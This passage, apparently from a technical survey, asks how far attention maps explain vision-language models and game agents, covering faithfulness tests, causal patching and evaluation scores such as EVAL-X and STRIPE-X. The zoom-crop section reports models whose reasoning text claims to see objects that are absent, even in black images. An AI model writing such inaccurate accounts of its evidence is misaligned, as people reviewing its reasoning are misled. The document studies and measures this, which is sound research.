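The rest of the picture also affects the answer. When Vo and colleagues removed or changed the background, the five leading models' accuracy rose from 17% to 38%, and the share of remembered answers fell from 76% to 35%. For animals, they kept only the part of the picture with the legs, which makes the species harder to recognise. The head and body may prompt the model to answer "four". If so, a map that is bright over the legs fails on exclusivity as well as use, because it leaves out something that affects the answer.

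Some models avoid much of the problem by marking what they count. Moondream, a model with only 2 billion parameters, has a counting mode that outputs a list of points, and Vo and colleagues took the length of the list as its answer. That answer was right for 74% of the altered animals. The visible points determine the answer, because deleting one lowers the count by one. The points can still be wrong, and Moondream scored 0% when it had to count the marks in one odd cell of a patterned grid.

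### Whether a focused map is a good sign

*Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation between how focused a model's attention was and whether its answer was right. People nevertheless tend to trust an answer more when the attention map has one sharp bright spot than when it is scattered. The paper tested LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, three open models with between 3 and 7 billion parameters. It measured focus by the entropy of the attention weights and by the number of separate bright areas beyond the first. Over 3,090 questions, the correlation with a right answer was −0.012 for entropy and 0.001 for the number of bright areas. With that many questions, even a correlation of 0.05 would have been distinguishable from zero.

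Neither measure depends on where the bright spot is, so a map focused on the wrong object counts as focused. Some patches may also get high weight whatever the question is, as attention sinks do in text. Liu and colleagues found isolated bright patches away from the evidence and smoothed out any that were more than ten times brighter than all their neighbours. A few such patches would lower a map's entropy and make it look focused. The near-zero correlation is therefore evidence against sharpness as a sign of reliability, but it doesn't show whether attention on the correct object is a better sign.

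In an error analysis of LLaVA-1.5, Mann and colleagues found near-perfect attention, meaning one tight bright area on the relevant object, in about 15% of 100 wrong answers. In one case the model attended only to a chair and answered "No" when asked whether there was a chair. About 22% of right answers came with scattered attention, defined as an entropy above 4.5, which is more spread out than equal weight on 90 of the 576 image patches. Most of these answers were to questions about the whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day, where there is no single place to look. The analysis does not give the share of right answers with near-perfect attention, so it cannot show whether such attention is a sign of a right answer.

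Attention did affect the answers. Masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 in PaliGemma. Some of that drop may not be due to the attended patches, since hiding any 30% of a picture might lower accuracy. A model can depend on what it attends to and still be wrong about it, so whether it uses the attended patches and whether it answers correctly have to be tested separately.

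### A right answer that disappears

*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) traces one such error through the layers of PaliGemma. The paper comes from largely the same team and reports the same correlations from the same data, so it is not an independent confirmation. The model was shown a dog in a red collar on a surfboard and asked whether the dog was wearing a collar. It answered "No", although its attention map had a single bright area and an entropy of 0.32, about as concentrated as if one or two patches had all the weight.

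To trace the error, the researchers used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to the vectors of an earlier layer. This gives a rough idea of which word the model would produce if it stopped there. Support for "Yes" rose over layers 0 to 10 and then fell, and by layer 14 of 18 "No" was well ahead. The model finally gave "No" a probability of only 55%, but the map does not show that the decision was this close.

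This is a single example, and the logit lens can be misleading in early layers, whose vectors the output step was never trained to decode. The focus measures also can't distinguish a bright spot on the collar from one elsewhere on the dog. In a second example, a model's map had three bright areas for a picture of three baseball players, but the model answered "Four" with 92% confidence. As with the Audi rings, counting from the map would have been more accurate than the model's answer.

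Other signals inside these models predict correctness better. A classifier given the vectors from one layer could tell right from wrong answers to yes-or-no questions about objects with an AUROC of 0.96 for LLaVA-1.5, 0.97 for Qwen2-VL and 0.74 for PaliGemma. A classifier given LLaVA-1.5's attention maps from all 32 layers reached 0.73. The attention weights therefore contain some information about whether the answer is right, but it is spread over 18,432 numbers and no viewer could pick it out by eye.

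### When the picture and a document disagree

Many systems give a model retrieved text along with the picture, which divides its attention between two sources. *The Illusion of Grounding* (Basavaraj and Chandel, 2026) tests what happens when the two conflict. Each picture was paired with either a true caption or one with a single detail, such as the animal or its colour, changed to a similar but false one. Four open models answered 2,000 questions. With the true caption, they were right 92% to 94% of the time. With the false caption, they switched to its false answer on 35% to 71% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. Newer commercial models are also misled. On 500 of the questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy fell from 97% to 60%.

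For each question, Basavaraj and Chandel divided the attention on the picture by the total attention on the picture and the text after it. They left out the tokens before the picture because these often act as attention sinks. In all four models, the picture's share tended to be lower when the answer followed the false caption, with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.77. This means that a randomly chosen answer that followed the caption would have a lower share than one that followed the picture about three times out of four.

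In three of the four models, the picture's share of attention rose when the caption was false, which seems to contradict this result. In Qwen2-VL, it rose by about 4 percentage points in the last third of the layers, yet the model still chose the caption's answer over the picture's on 948 of the 2,000 questions. Both results can hold because a conflict between caption and picture seems to draw a little more attention to the picture on every kind of question, while the model still tends to choose the caption's answer on the questions where the picture gets the least attention. A rise in attention to the picture therefore doesn't show that the model is relying on it more than on the text.

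Basavaraj and Chandel treat the association as a correlation only. If an early layer already determines the caption's answer, later layers might attend less to the picture, and the low share would then be a result of the decision. Some answers also match the caption for another reason. The researchers built pairs of questions in which, for example, one picture shows a cat with a caption about a dog, and the other shows a dog with a caption about a cat. In 28% to 41% of the pairs, the model gave the same answer both times, so its answer matched the picture in one case and the caption in the other. The model was probably just biased towards that answer.

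### Replacing the crop

Some recent models crop and zoom into parts of a picture while they reason, and the crops appear in their written reasoning. This looks like better evidence than a heat map that the model uses those parts, because the model selects the crop, receives it as a new image and writes about it. An experimenter can also replace the crop before the model receives it.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, tested three such models, DeepEyes, PixelReasoner and CodeV, on questions about small details in large pictures. When a model requested its first crop, the researchers gave it either a crop centred on the relevant object or a random crop that did not contain it. They then checked whether the model's next piece of reasoning included a claim that the object was there. The table also includes FaithTwI, a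 model they trained themselves.

| Model | Claims to see the object when it is in the crop | Claims to see it when it is not | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.4% | 98.8% | −0.4 |
| PixelReasoner | 97.7% | 56.9% | 40.8 |
| CodeV | 12.1% | 0.7% | 11.4 |
| FaithTwI | 91.3% | 2.2% | 89.1 |

The difference between the two columns shows how much the content of the crop affects what the model writes about it. For DeepEyes, the content has practically no effect. CodeV makes the opposite error, usually writing that an object is absent when it is in plain view. Its developers had rewarded it for zooming into the correct region, so training a model to look in the right place evidently does not ensure that it recognizes what is there.

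These figures measure what the models write about the crop, which can differ from how the crop affects their final answers. People who deny noticing a line can often still guess which side it was on, and CodeV's answer might likewise depend on something in the crop that its text reports as absent. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, DeepEyes and PixelReasoner produced text saying the object was visible even in a completely black image. Both still answered the question correctly, which they could do without the crop because the original picture remained available throughout.

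All three models zoomed on more than 94% of questions, but zooming raised their accuracy by at most 3 percentage points and sometimes lowered it. This suggests that the models reach most of their answers without relying on the crops, because otherwise removing the tool should have lowered accuracy much more.

Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's training to find out how this happened. During training, the model's accuracy without zooming rose from 72% to 83% on one set of questions, while the rate at which it claimed to see an absent object rose from 52% to 100%. The training rewarded correct answers, which the model could increasingly give from the whole picture, so it was not penalised for ignoring the crop.

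Their remedy is to train only on questions where a correct crop still helps. At each stage, they compare the current model's accuracy with and without the correct crop, and keep a question if

accuracy(picture and crop) − accuracy(picture alone) ≥ δ

where δ is a minimum gain that they set in advance. As the model improves, questions that it can answer from the whole picture drop out. FaithTwI, which they trained in this way with an added reward for answering directly when zooming was unnecessary, was right about the presence of the object in 94.5% of the replaced crops. It also answered more questions correctly than the model it was built from, 90% against 79% on the same benchmark. With crops that it chose itself, it still claimed to see the object in 18% of those that missed it.

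When Vo and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini image tools, including zoom, for the altered pictures, it used them on only 30% of the questions. It answered 52% of those correctly, compared with 25% of all questions. The gap may overstate how much the tools help, because o4-mini chose when to use them and may have done so when something already looked odd.

### Maps as a way of finding evidence

Much of this evidence concerns whether attention predicts a right answer. If a model's attention lands on the relevant part of the image almost every time, it will do so for right and wrong answers alike. An attention map then can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, even though it is an excellent guide to where the relevant part is.

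Liu and colleagues' results support this defence. With the best layers selected, attention separated evidence patches from the rest with an AUROC between 79% and 85% in all six models they scored. Another method, which locates evidence from the model's gradients (measures of how small changes affect its output), scored between 68% and 81%. Someone checking a total on a receipt could use the bright area to find the right line and then read the number themselves, without assuming that the model had read it correctly, or at all.

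The method has been tested mainly on questions whose answer is in one small part of the picture, and the researchers needed human-drawn boxes to select the layers. An AUROC of 80% also means that a patch from elsewhere outranks a patch of evidence in one comparison out of five, so in a picture with hundreds of patches, the highest-ranked patch can still be in the wrong place.

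## How to test whether an attention map is complete

An attention map can direct someone to the right line of a receipt and still omit much of what determined the model's answer. To find out how much, a researcher has to look for influences outside the highlighted area. Four procedures do this: tracing the network's connections, replacing what the network did not attend to, replacing what it did attend to, and changing the locations reported as chosen. Each procedure misses some influences, but the others can detect some of those.

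### Tracing every path

Researchers can take an artificial network apart in a way they cannot with a brain. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes deep learning models as closed, deterministic systems in which researchers know every causal link between the components. A trace of those links works backwards:

1. Start at the action and list everything that feeds directly into it.
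2. Do the same for each item on the list, until every path ends at an input such as a pixel or a reward.
3. Mark the paths that avoid the attention stage.
4. For the other paths, work out how much of the input each location already draws on when attention selects it.
5. If the network has a memory, repeat the trace for earlier time steps.

For the Atari agent, this test reveals the previous action and reward, the cells that cover 36 pixels instead of 8, and the recurrent layer that passes information between cells.

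Of the four procedures, only tracing can prove that an input cannot influence the action, because an input with no path to the action cannot affect it in any situation. Tracing does not show whether the network uses a path that exists. It rules out few inputs in a transformer, because residual connections and repeated blending create paths from nearly every token to the output.

### Replacing the surroundings

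The most direct way to test whether only the attended content drives a decision is to keep that content and replace everything else with material from other real inputs. For example, if a map highlights a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man, the researcher keeps those pixels, fills the rest of the screen from another frame and checks whether the agent makes the same move. If the move changes, something outside the highlighted area affected the decision.

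New surroundings can also attract attention, so the researcher should run the test in two versions. In the first, the researcher keeps the original attention weights fixed, so a changed move suggests a bypass or blended content. In the second, the network recomputes its attention. If more moves change in this version, the extra changes come from attention selecting different locations. AttentionAgent would pass the first version automatically, because its controller would receive the same coordinates. It would probably fail the second, because a fireball in the new surroundings could displace one of the ten locations it selects.

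A soft attention map has no clear cutoff, so the researcher also has to decide how much attention a square needs to count as attended. If the agent's move changes when they keep only the bright squares, they can repeat the test, this time keeping the full receptive field of each bright cell. If the move then stays the same, the first result probably came from blending, because each cell also carries information from the squares around it.

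### Replacing the attended content

The reverse procedure tests whether the agent uses the content it attends to. The researcher changes the content at the attended locations and leaves the rest alone, as in the experiments that swapped the crops of vision-language models. The replacement should come from an input where the agent acts differently. Otherwise, the action may stay the same only because the new content leads to the same action.

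Using the same replacement frame for both procedures makes the results easier to interpret. This is what they mean for one original frame, if the agent makes a different move in the replacement frame:

| Move with new surroundings | Move with new attended content | What the original move depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Different | The attended content was enough |
| Different | Same | The surroundings were enough |
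| Different | Different | The agent needed both |
| Same | Same | Either was enough without the other |

### Changing the reported locations

The fourth procedure tests whether the selection itself encodes information. It keeps the content the same but changes where it appears to come from. For example, a researcher could take the network that named a digit from one selected pixel and reveal a different pixel of the same brightness. If the answer changes, the network was using information carried by the pixel's location.

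An agent that steers around objects should use their locations, so changing a fireball's coordinates should change how the agent dodges. The researcher therefore needs to test changes that have no meaning in the game, such as swapping one patch of AttentionAgent's status panel for another. This test can miss a code that the swap preserves, such as one based on how many selected patches are on the panel.

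Sometimes a researcher cannot separate the content from the location. In the troponin example, the selector's choice between a heart scan and a chest X-ray reveals a blood test result, but the researcher cannot present the contents of a heart scan as a chest X-ray. Detecting that kind of encoding requires a statistical method.

### What a clean result establishes

Suppose a researcher replaces the surroundings in 1,000 independent trials and no action changes. The true rate of changed actions, p, could still be above zero. The chance of seeing no changes is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, and the upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

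(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

If none of 1,000 actions changes, the researcher can be 95% confident that the rate of change is below about 0.3%. For any large number of trials n without a change, the upper limit is roughly 3/n. If 12 of the 1,000 actions change, the estimated rate is 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6% to 2.1%.

A rate of 0.3% would still mean about three affected moves in a game of 1,000. The limit also applies only to inputs like those in the test. If a leak matters only when the input contains an object that appears once in 10,000 inputs, 1,000 trials have a 90% chance of never including that object.

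Researchers can easily overcount independent trials, because neighbouring frames of a game are nearly identical. If the 1,000 frames came from ten games and the frames within each game behaved alike, the researcher would have only ten independent trials, and the limit would be 26%.

Counting changed actions can also miss smaller effects. If new surroundings lower the probability of a left turn from 0.9 to 0.6, left is still the most likely move. Comparing the probabilities of all the moves can detect such effects. If the agent samples its moves from those probabilities, the researcher also has to run the unchanged input several times to see how often the move differs by chance.

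### Testing interpretations of game agents

Atrey and colleagues found that their Amidar agent's maps did not track how close enemies were. They also tested two other interpretations by changing the game, one of them in Breakout, where players knock a tunnel through a wall of bricks so that the ball can bounce around behind it. Their agent's map was bright over the tunnel, which fits the popular idea that such agents learn to aim at tunnels. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels in general, the brightness should have followed the tunnel when the researchers moved the bricks sideways. Instead, the map became dimmer over the tunnel when they moved it left and brighter when they moved it right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.

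The brightness therefore depended on where the tunnel was, which undermines the map as evidence that the agent aims. The experiment didn't measure where the ball went, though, so the agent may still aim.

The other interpretation came from Amidar, where the score display was often as bright on the attention map as the player's character. One explanation was that the agent had memorised the game and used the score to look up its next moves. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, fixing it for the whole game, and counting down from 3,000. They ran each version 50 times and measured the first 1,000 steps.

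The agent earned fewer points when the score display was wrong, usually because it died earlier, so the display affected its play. The size of the loss varied between the four versions, but the score's brightness on the map changed over time in nearly the same way as in normal play. Correlations between the change in points and the change in brightness ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant. The map correctly highlighted an influence that a viewer might have dismissed, but it gave almost no indication of which changes would harm the agent.

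### A lookup that the map does not show

*Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow*, a blog post from June 2026, describes a simple behaviour with a misleading attention map. A small transformer receives an address and a row of memory cells, and must output the bit stored at that address. When the author flipped the bit in the addressed cell, the output followed it about 99.5% of the time. Flipping any other cell changed the output about 0.5% of the time.

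With a small memory, the attention maps showed the lookup. One layer collected the address, and the next attended strongly to the right cell. With a larger memory, the model still answered correctly, but for most addresses its attention hardly concentrated on the right cell.

The author then used *causal patching*, which works as follows:

1. Run the model on an input and store its internal vectors.
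2. Flip the addressed bit and run the model again, which changes the answer.
3. During this second run, put back one stored vector, from a single layer and position.
4. Check whether the original answer returns, and repeat for every layer and position.

The vectors that restored the answer formed a trail from the addressed cell to the output position. The bit had moved over several layers along the residual stream, the running vectors that the residual connections carry forward. The data refuted the simpler explanations that one layer refines a lookup begun by earlier ones and that the heads divide the addresses among themselves.

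The flip test doesn't quite justify the post's claim of "airtight" evidence that the model reads the addressed cell and nothing else, because the 0.5% figure applies to one cell at a time. In a 64-cell memory, if each of the 63 unaddressed cells mattered on a different 0.5% of inputs, the output would depend on an unaddressed cell for nearly a third of inputs. Replacing all the unaddressed cells at once would test for this. The flip test is still good evidence of which cell matters most, unlike the attention map.

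### A predictor that cannot learn the code

For displays like the heart scan, Jethani and colleagues test how well a separate network can predict the answer from the displayed values alone. A network trained only on complete images may fail on a mostly blank one just because its training included none. ROAR, an earlier method, avoids this problem by retraining a network on the selector's own displays, but that network can then learn any code the selector uses to signal the answer through its choice of pixels.

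Their method, EVAL-X, trains the network on random displays. For every training image, a coin toss decides whether to reveal or hide each feature. The network q learns to predict the label y by maximising the average of

log q(y | m(x, r))

where r is the random selection and m(x, r) is the image with the other features blanked out. The coin tosses have nothing to do with the image, so the pattern of blanks carries no information about the label, and the network can learn only from the revealed values. With perfect training, its output is the probability of each label given the values at any set of locations. This corresponds to the right-hand term in the definition of exclusivity, which predicts from the content alone.

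REAL-X turns the same idea into a way of training selectors. Its predictor learns from random selections, as in EVAL-X, while its selector learns to reveal a few features that help this predictor. A selector that signals the answer through its choice gains nothing, because the predictor has not learned what any choice means. To check that other training details did not explain the difference, Jethani and colleagues also built BASE-X, which uses the same training method as REAL-X but lets the predictor learn from the selector's choices. These are the results on handwritten digits, where a network given the full image is right 97.8% of the time:

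| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

EVAL-X could be unreliable for L2X's single pixels, because random masks reveal about half of the 784 pixels and almost never just one. But a simple calculation supports the result. If a pixel is either black or white, it can split the ten digits into only two groups, so the best possible guess is right about 20% of the time, far below L2X's 96%.

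On the chest X-rays, INVASE and BASE-X scored 52.3% and 51.7% under EVAL-X. This was no better than L2X and only slightly better than guessing, although each method's own predictor was right at least 73% of the time. REAL-X did best under EVAL-X. The two radiologists also preferred it, ranking it 1.08 out of four on average over 50 X-rays, compared with 3.57 for L2X.

EVAL-X is an approximation because one network has to handle every possible selection of features, and Ellinson and colleagues point out that the number of selections grows exponentially with the number of features. Artificial data with 11 features has only 2,048 selections, so Jethani and colleagues could train a separate network for each one. EVAL-X's scores were lower than those of the separate networks by at most 0.027 in AUROC, and REAL-X ranked first under both evaluations. REAL-X's own predictor also has to handle random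 selections, which led REAL-X to reveal a larger share of irrelevant features than INVASE (3% to 11%, compared with 1% to 3%).

A researcher could test an agent's attention map in this way by training EVAL-X to predict the agent's actions instead of the correct answers. The result would show whether the map contains enough information to predict the action, but not whether the agent used that information. For example, wet pavement on a map might predict when a driving model brakes, even if the model brakes because of a separate rain sensor.

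### When the display is very small

Puli and colleagues proved that a display with the best possible EVAL-X score never contains encoding. But a display limited to one or two features may be unable to reach that score, and EVAL-X can then give a higher score to a display that encodes than to one that doesn't.

Their example with three coins, in which coin c determines whether the answer usually matches coin a or coin b, shows how. EVAL-X's score is the average natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer, so 0 is perfect and guessing between two equally likely answers gives −0.69. Suppose the selector looks at c and displays only the coin that matters. EVAL-X doesn't know this rule and gives the displayed side a probability of 0.7. That side is correct 90% of the time, so the score is

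0.9 ln 0.7 + 0.1 ln 0.3 ≈ −0.44

A selector that always displays coin a encodes nothing, but it scores only −0.61, because a matches the answer just 70% of the time.

Puli and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for encoding. For each display, they measure the mutual information between the answer and the fact that the selector chose those locations, given the values there. This is zero if the choice adds nothing to the values. Their score, STRIPE-X, is

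STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − αφ

where φ is the average of this mutual information and α sets the size of the penalty. They used α = 20. In the coin example, φ is about 0.10 for the selector that hides c, which gives these scores:

| What the selector displays | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|
| Coin c and the coin that matters | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Only the coin that matters | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always coin a | −0.61 | −0.61 |
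| Always coin c | −0.69 | −0.69 |

Without encoding, the score cannot fall below −0.69 in this example, because the predictor can still guess when the display is useless. A lower score is therefore a sign of encoding. In the animal pictures where one half's colour determined which picture gave the answer, EVAL-X scored a selector that hid the colour higher (−0.41) than one that always displayed the same picture (−0.61). STRIPE-X reversed the order by lowering the first score to −0.87. It also flagged REAL-X, which had learned the same colour-hiding selection. Llama 3's lists of the words it had relied on in film reviews scored −2.78.

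Researchers have to estimate φ with trained classifiers, and multiplying the estimate by 20 also multiplies its error by 20. A display without encoding could therefore get a bad score by mistake, so borderline results need checking by hand.

### Inputs that could never occur

A common objection to all these replacements is that they produce inputs unlike anything in training. Covering a ghost on an Atari screen with a grey square removes the ghost, but the network may react to the square. Atrey and colleagues avoided such edits, which they call distortions, by using ToyBox, a version of Atari games built for experiments. They changed the state of the game, and ToyBox then drew the screen as usual. Even natural-looking changes can alter too much at once. Moving the player to test the effect of one enemy also changes the player's distance to all the others.

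Filling in hidden features with material from real inputs reduces the problem, but the joins can still look wrong. Ellinson and colleagues explain that replacement values should ideally come from the distribution of the hidden features given the visible ones, so that snow never appears in a July scene. This distribution is hard to model, so they draw each feature separately and accept some unlikely combinations.

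If replacing the surroundings of the attended content produces an odd input, the oddness will usually cause extra changes in the agent's action and make the attention map look less complete than it is. Finding no change is therefore more convincing than finding many changes. When a researcher replaces the attended content instead, the same extra changes can be mistaken for evidence that the agent uses that content.

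Comparing an edit with an equally large one elsewhere in the image helps to show why it harms an agent. Selder and colleagues did this in Breakout by recolouring the bricks in one test and a similar number of pixels in the score display and upper wall in another. If both edits harm the agent equally, general disruption is a likely cause, but if only the brick edit does, the content of the bricks is a better explanation.

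Atrey and colleagues warn that making repeated changes within one game would not work well on agents with a memory, because they can remember what came before. A researcher can start each trial from a fresh copy of the agent's memory, but would then miss a leak that builds up over many steps.

### Redundant information

If an agent can learn about a ghost from either of two copies of the same information, removing one copy will not change its move. A researcher who removes one copy at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters. If X₁ and X₂ are the two copies and A is the action, the conditional mutual information terms I(A;X₁ | X₂) and I(A;X₂ | X₁) are both zero, although the mutual information I(A;X₁,X₂) is not. The same happens in language models, where switching off one attention head often has little effect because other heads perform the same function.

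Swapping material in both directions solves part of this problem. Suppose the agent turns in a frame with a ghost both inside and outside the attended area, and goes straight in a frame with no ghost. A third frame combines the attended content of the first with the surroundings of the second. If the agent turns in the third frame, the attended content influenced its move, because only that content differs from the second frame. If it goes straight, the surroundings influenced its move, because only they differ from the first frame. One of the two swaps must therefore reveal an influence.

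This works because the attended area and its surroundings together make up the whole screen. It fails if the agent's memory holds another copy, which neither swap replaces. It also fails if researchers test small regions one by one. For example, if an agent turns whenever at least two of three regions show a ghost, changing any one region has no effect when all three start with a ghost or when none does.

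### Limiting what attention can write

Designers can limit how much information gets through instead of searching for leaks afterwards. In *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, Murphy (2026) did this for a small vision transformer with 12 layers of three attention heads each. Patches exchange information only through attention, so Murphy placed a bottleneck after each of the 36 heads, just before the head's output joins the residual stream.

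Each bottleneck converts a head's output into a few numbers and adds noise. For each number, a small network sets a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the model draws a random value from the bell curve they describe. A second small network turns the random values back into an update for the patch. Training charges a price for every number that differs from standard noise, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

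cost = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The KL penalty is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If μ is always 0 and σ is always 1, the penalty is zero and the patch receives pure noise, which contains nothing about the image. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the penalty is 0.82 nats, or about 1.2 bits. The average penalty is an upper limit on the mutual information between the head's output and what the patch receives. This limit includes anything encoded in the attention weights, which we can't rule out from an attention map alone, because the bottleneck comes after the weighted average.

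Murphy trained the models to minimise their classification error plus β times the total communication penalty, so a larger β penalises communication more heavily. A model can still communicate more for images that need it, because there is no fixed cap.

On photographs from 100 classes, the transformer was right 78.2% of the time normally and 69.2% with attention removed. Letting attention carry about one nat of information for every ten patches raised accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points over the version without attention. About one nat per patch added roughly 2 more points, leaving the model 5 or 6 points below the normal transformer. With β set to zero, the model came within about 1 point of normal accuracy, so most of the loss comes from restricting communication rather than from adding the bottlenecks.

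The image has 196 patches, so even the small budget of one nat for every ten patches allows about 28 bits per image, while identifying one of 100 classes takes only 6.6 bits. The limit therefore doesn't rule out that some patches compute the answer and pass it to others.

The restriction makes the communication simple enough to study. At β = 10, only one of the 36 heads sent any appreciable information, and 99% of patches received less than 0.5 nats from it. This head seemed to mark patches that resemble others in the same image. To test this, Murphy pasted copies of a random patch elsewhere in each of 1,024 images. The head's message to the original patch shifted further as the number of copies rose from 4 to 16 to 64. Models trained from two other random starting points developed a similar head. At β = 0.01, all 36 heads were active and were much harder to interpret one at a time.

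A heat map drawn over the image can also show how much information each patch received. This map covers only communication between patches, which is part of the decision. The model averages all the patches before it classifies the image, so a patch that received nothing still contributes what its own pixels contain. Without attention, the patches of one image often favour more than 50 different classes between them, and the average determines the answer. A complete record would therefore also have to show each patch's contribution to that average.
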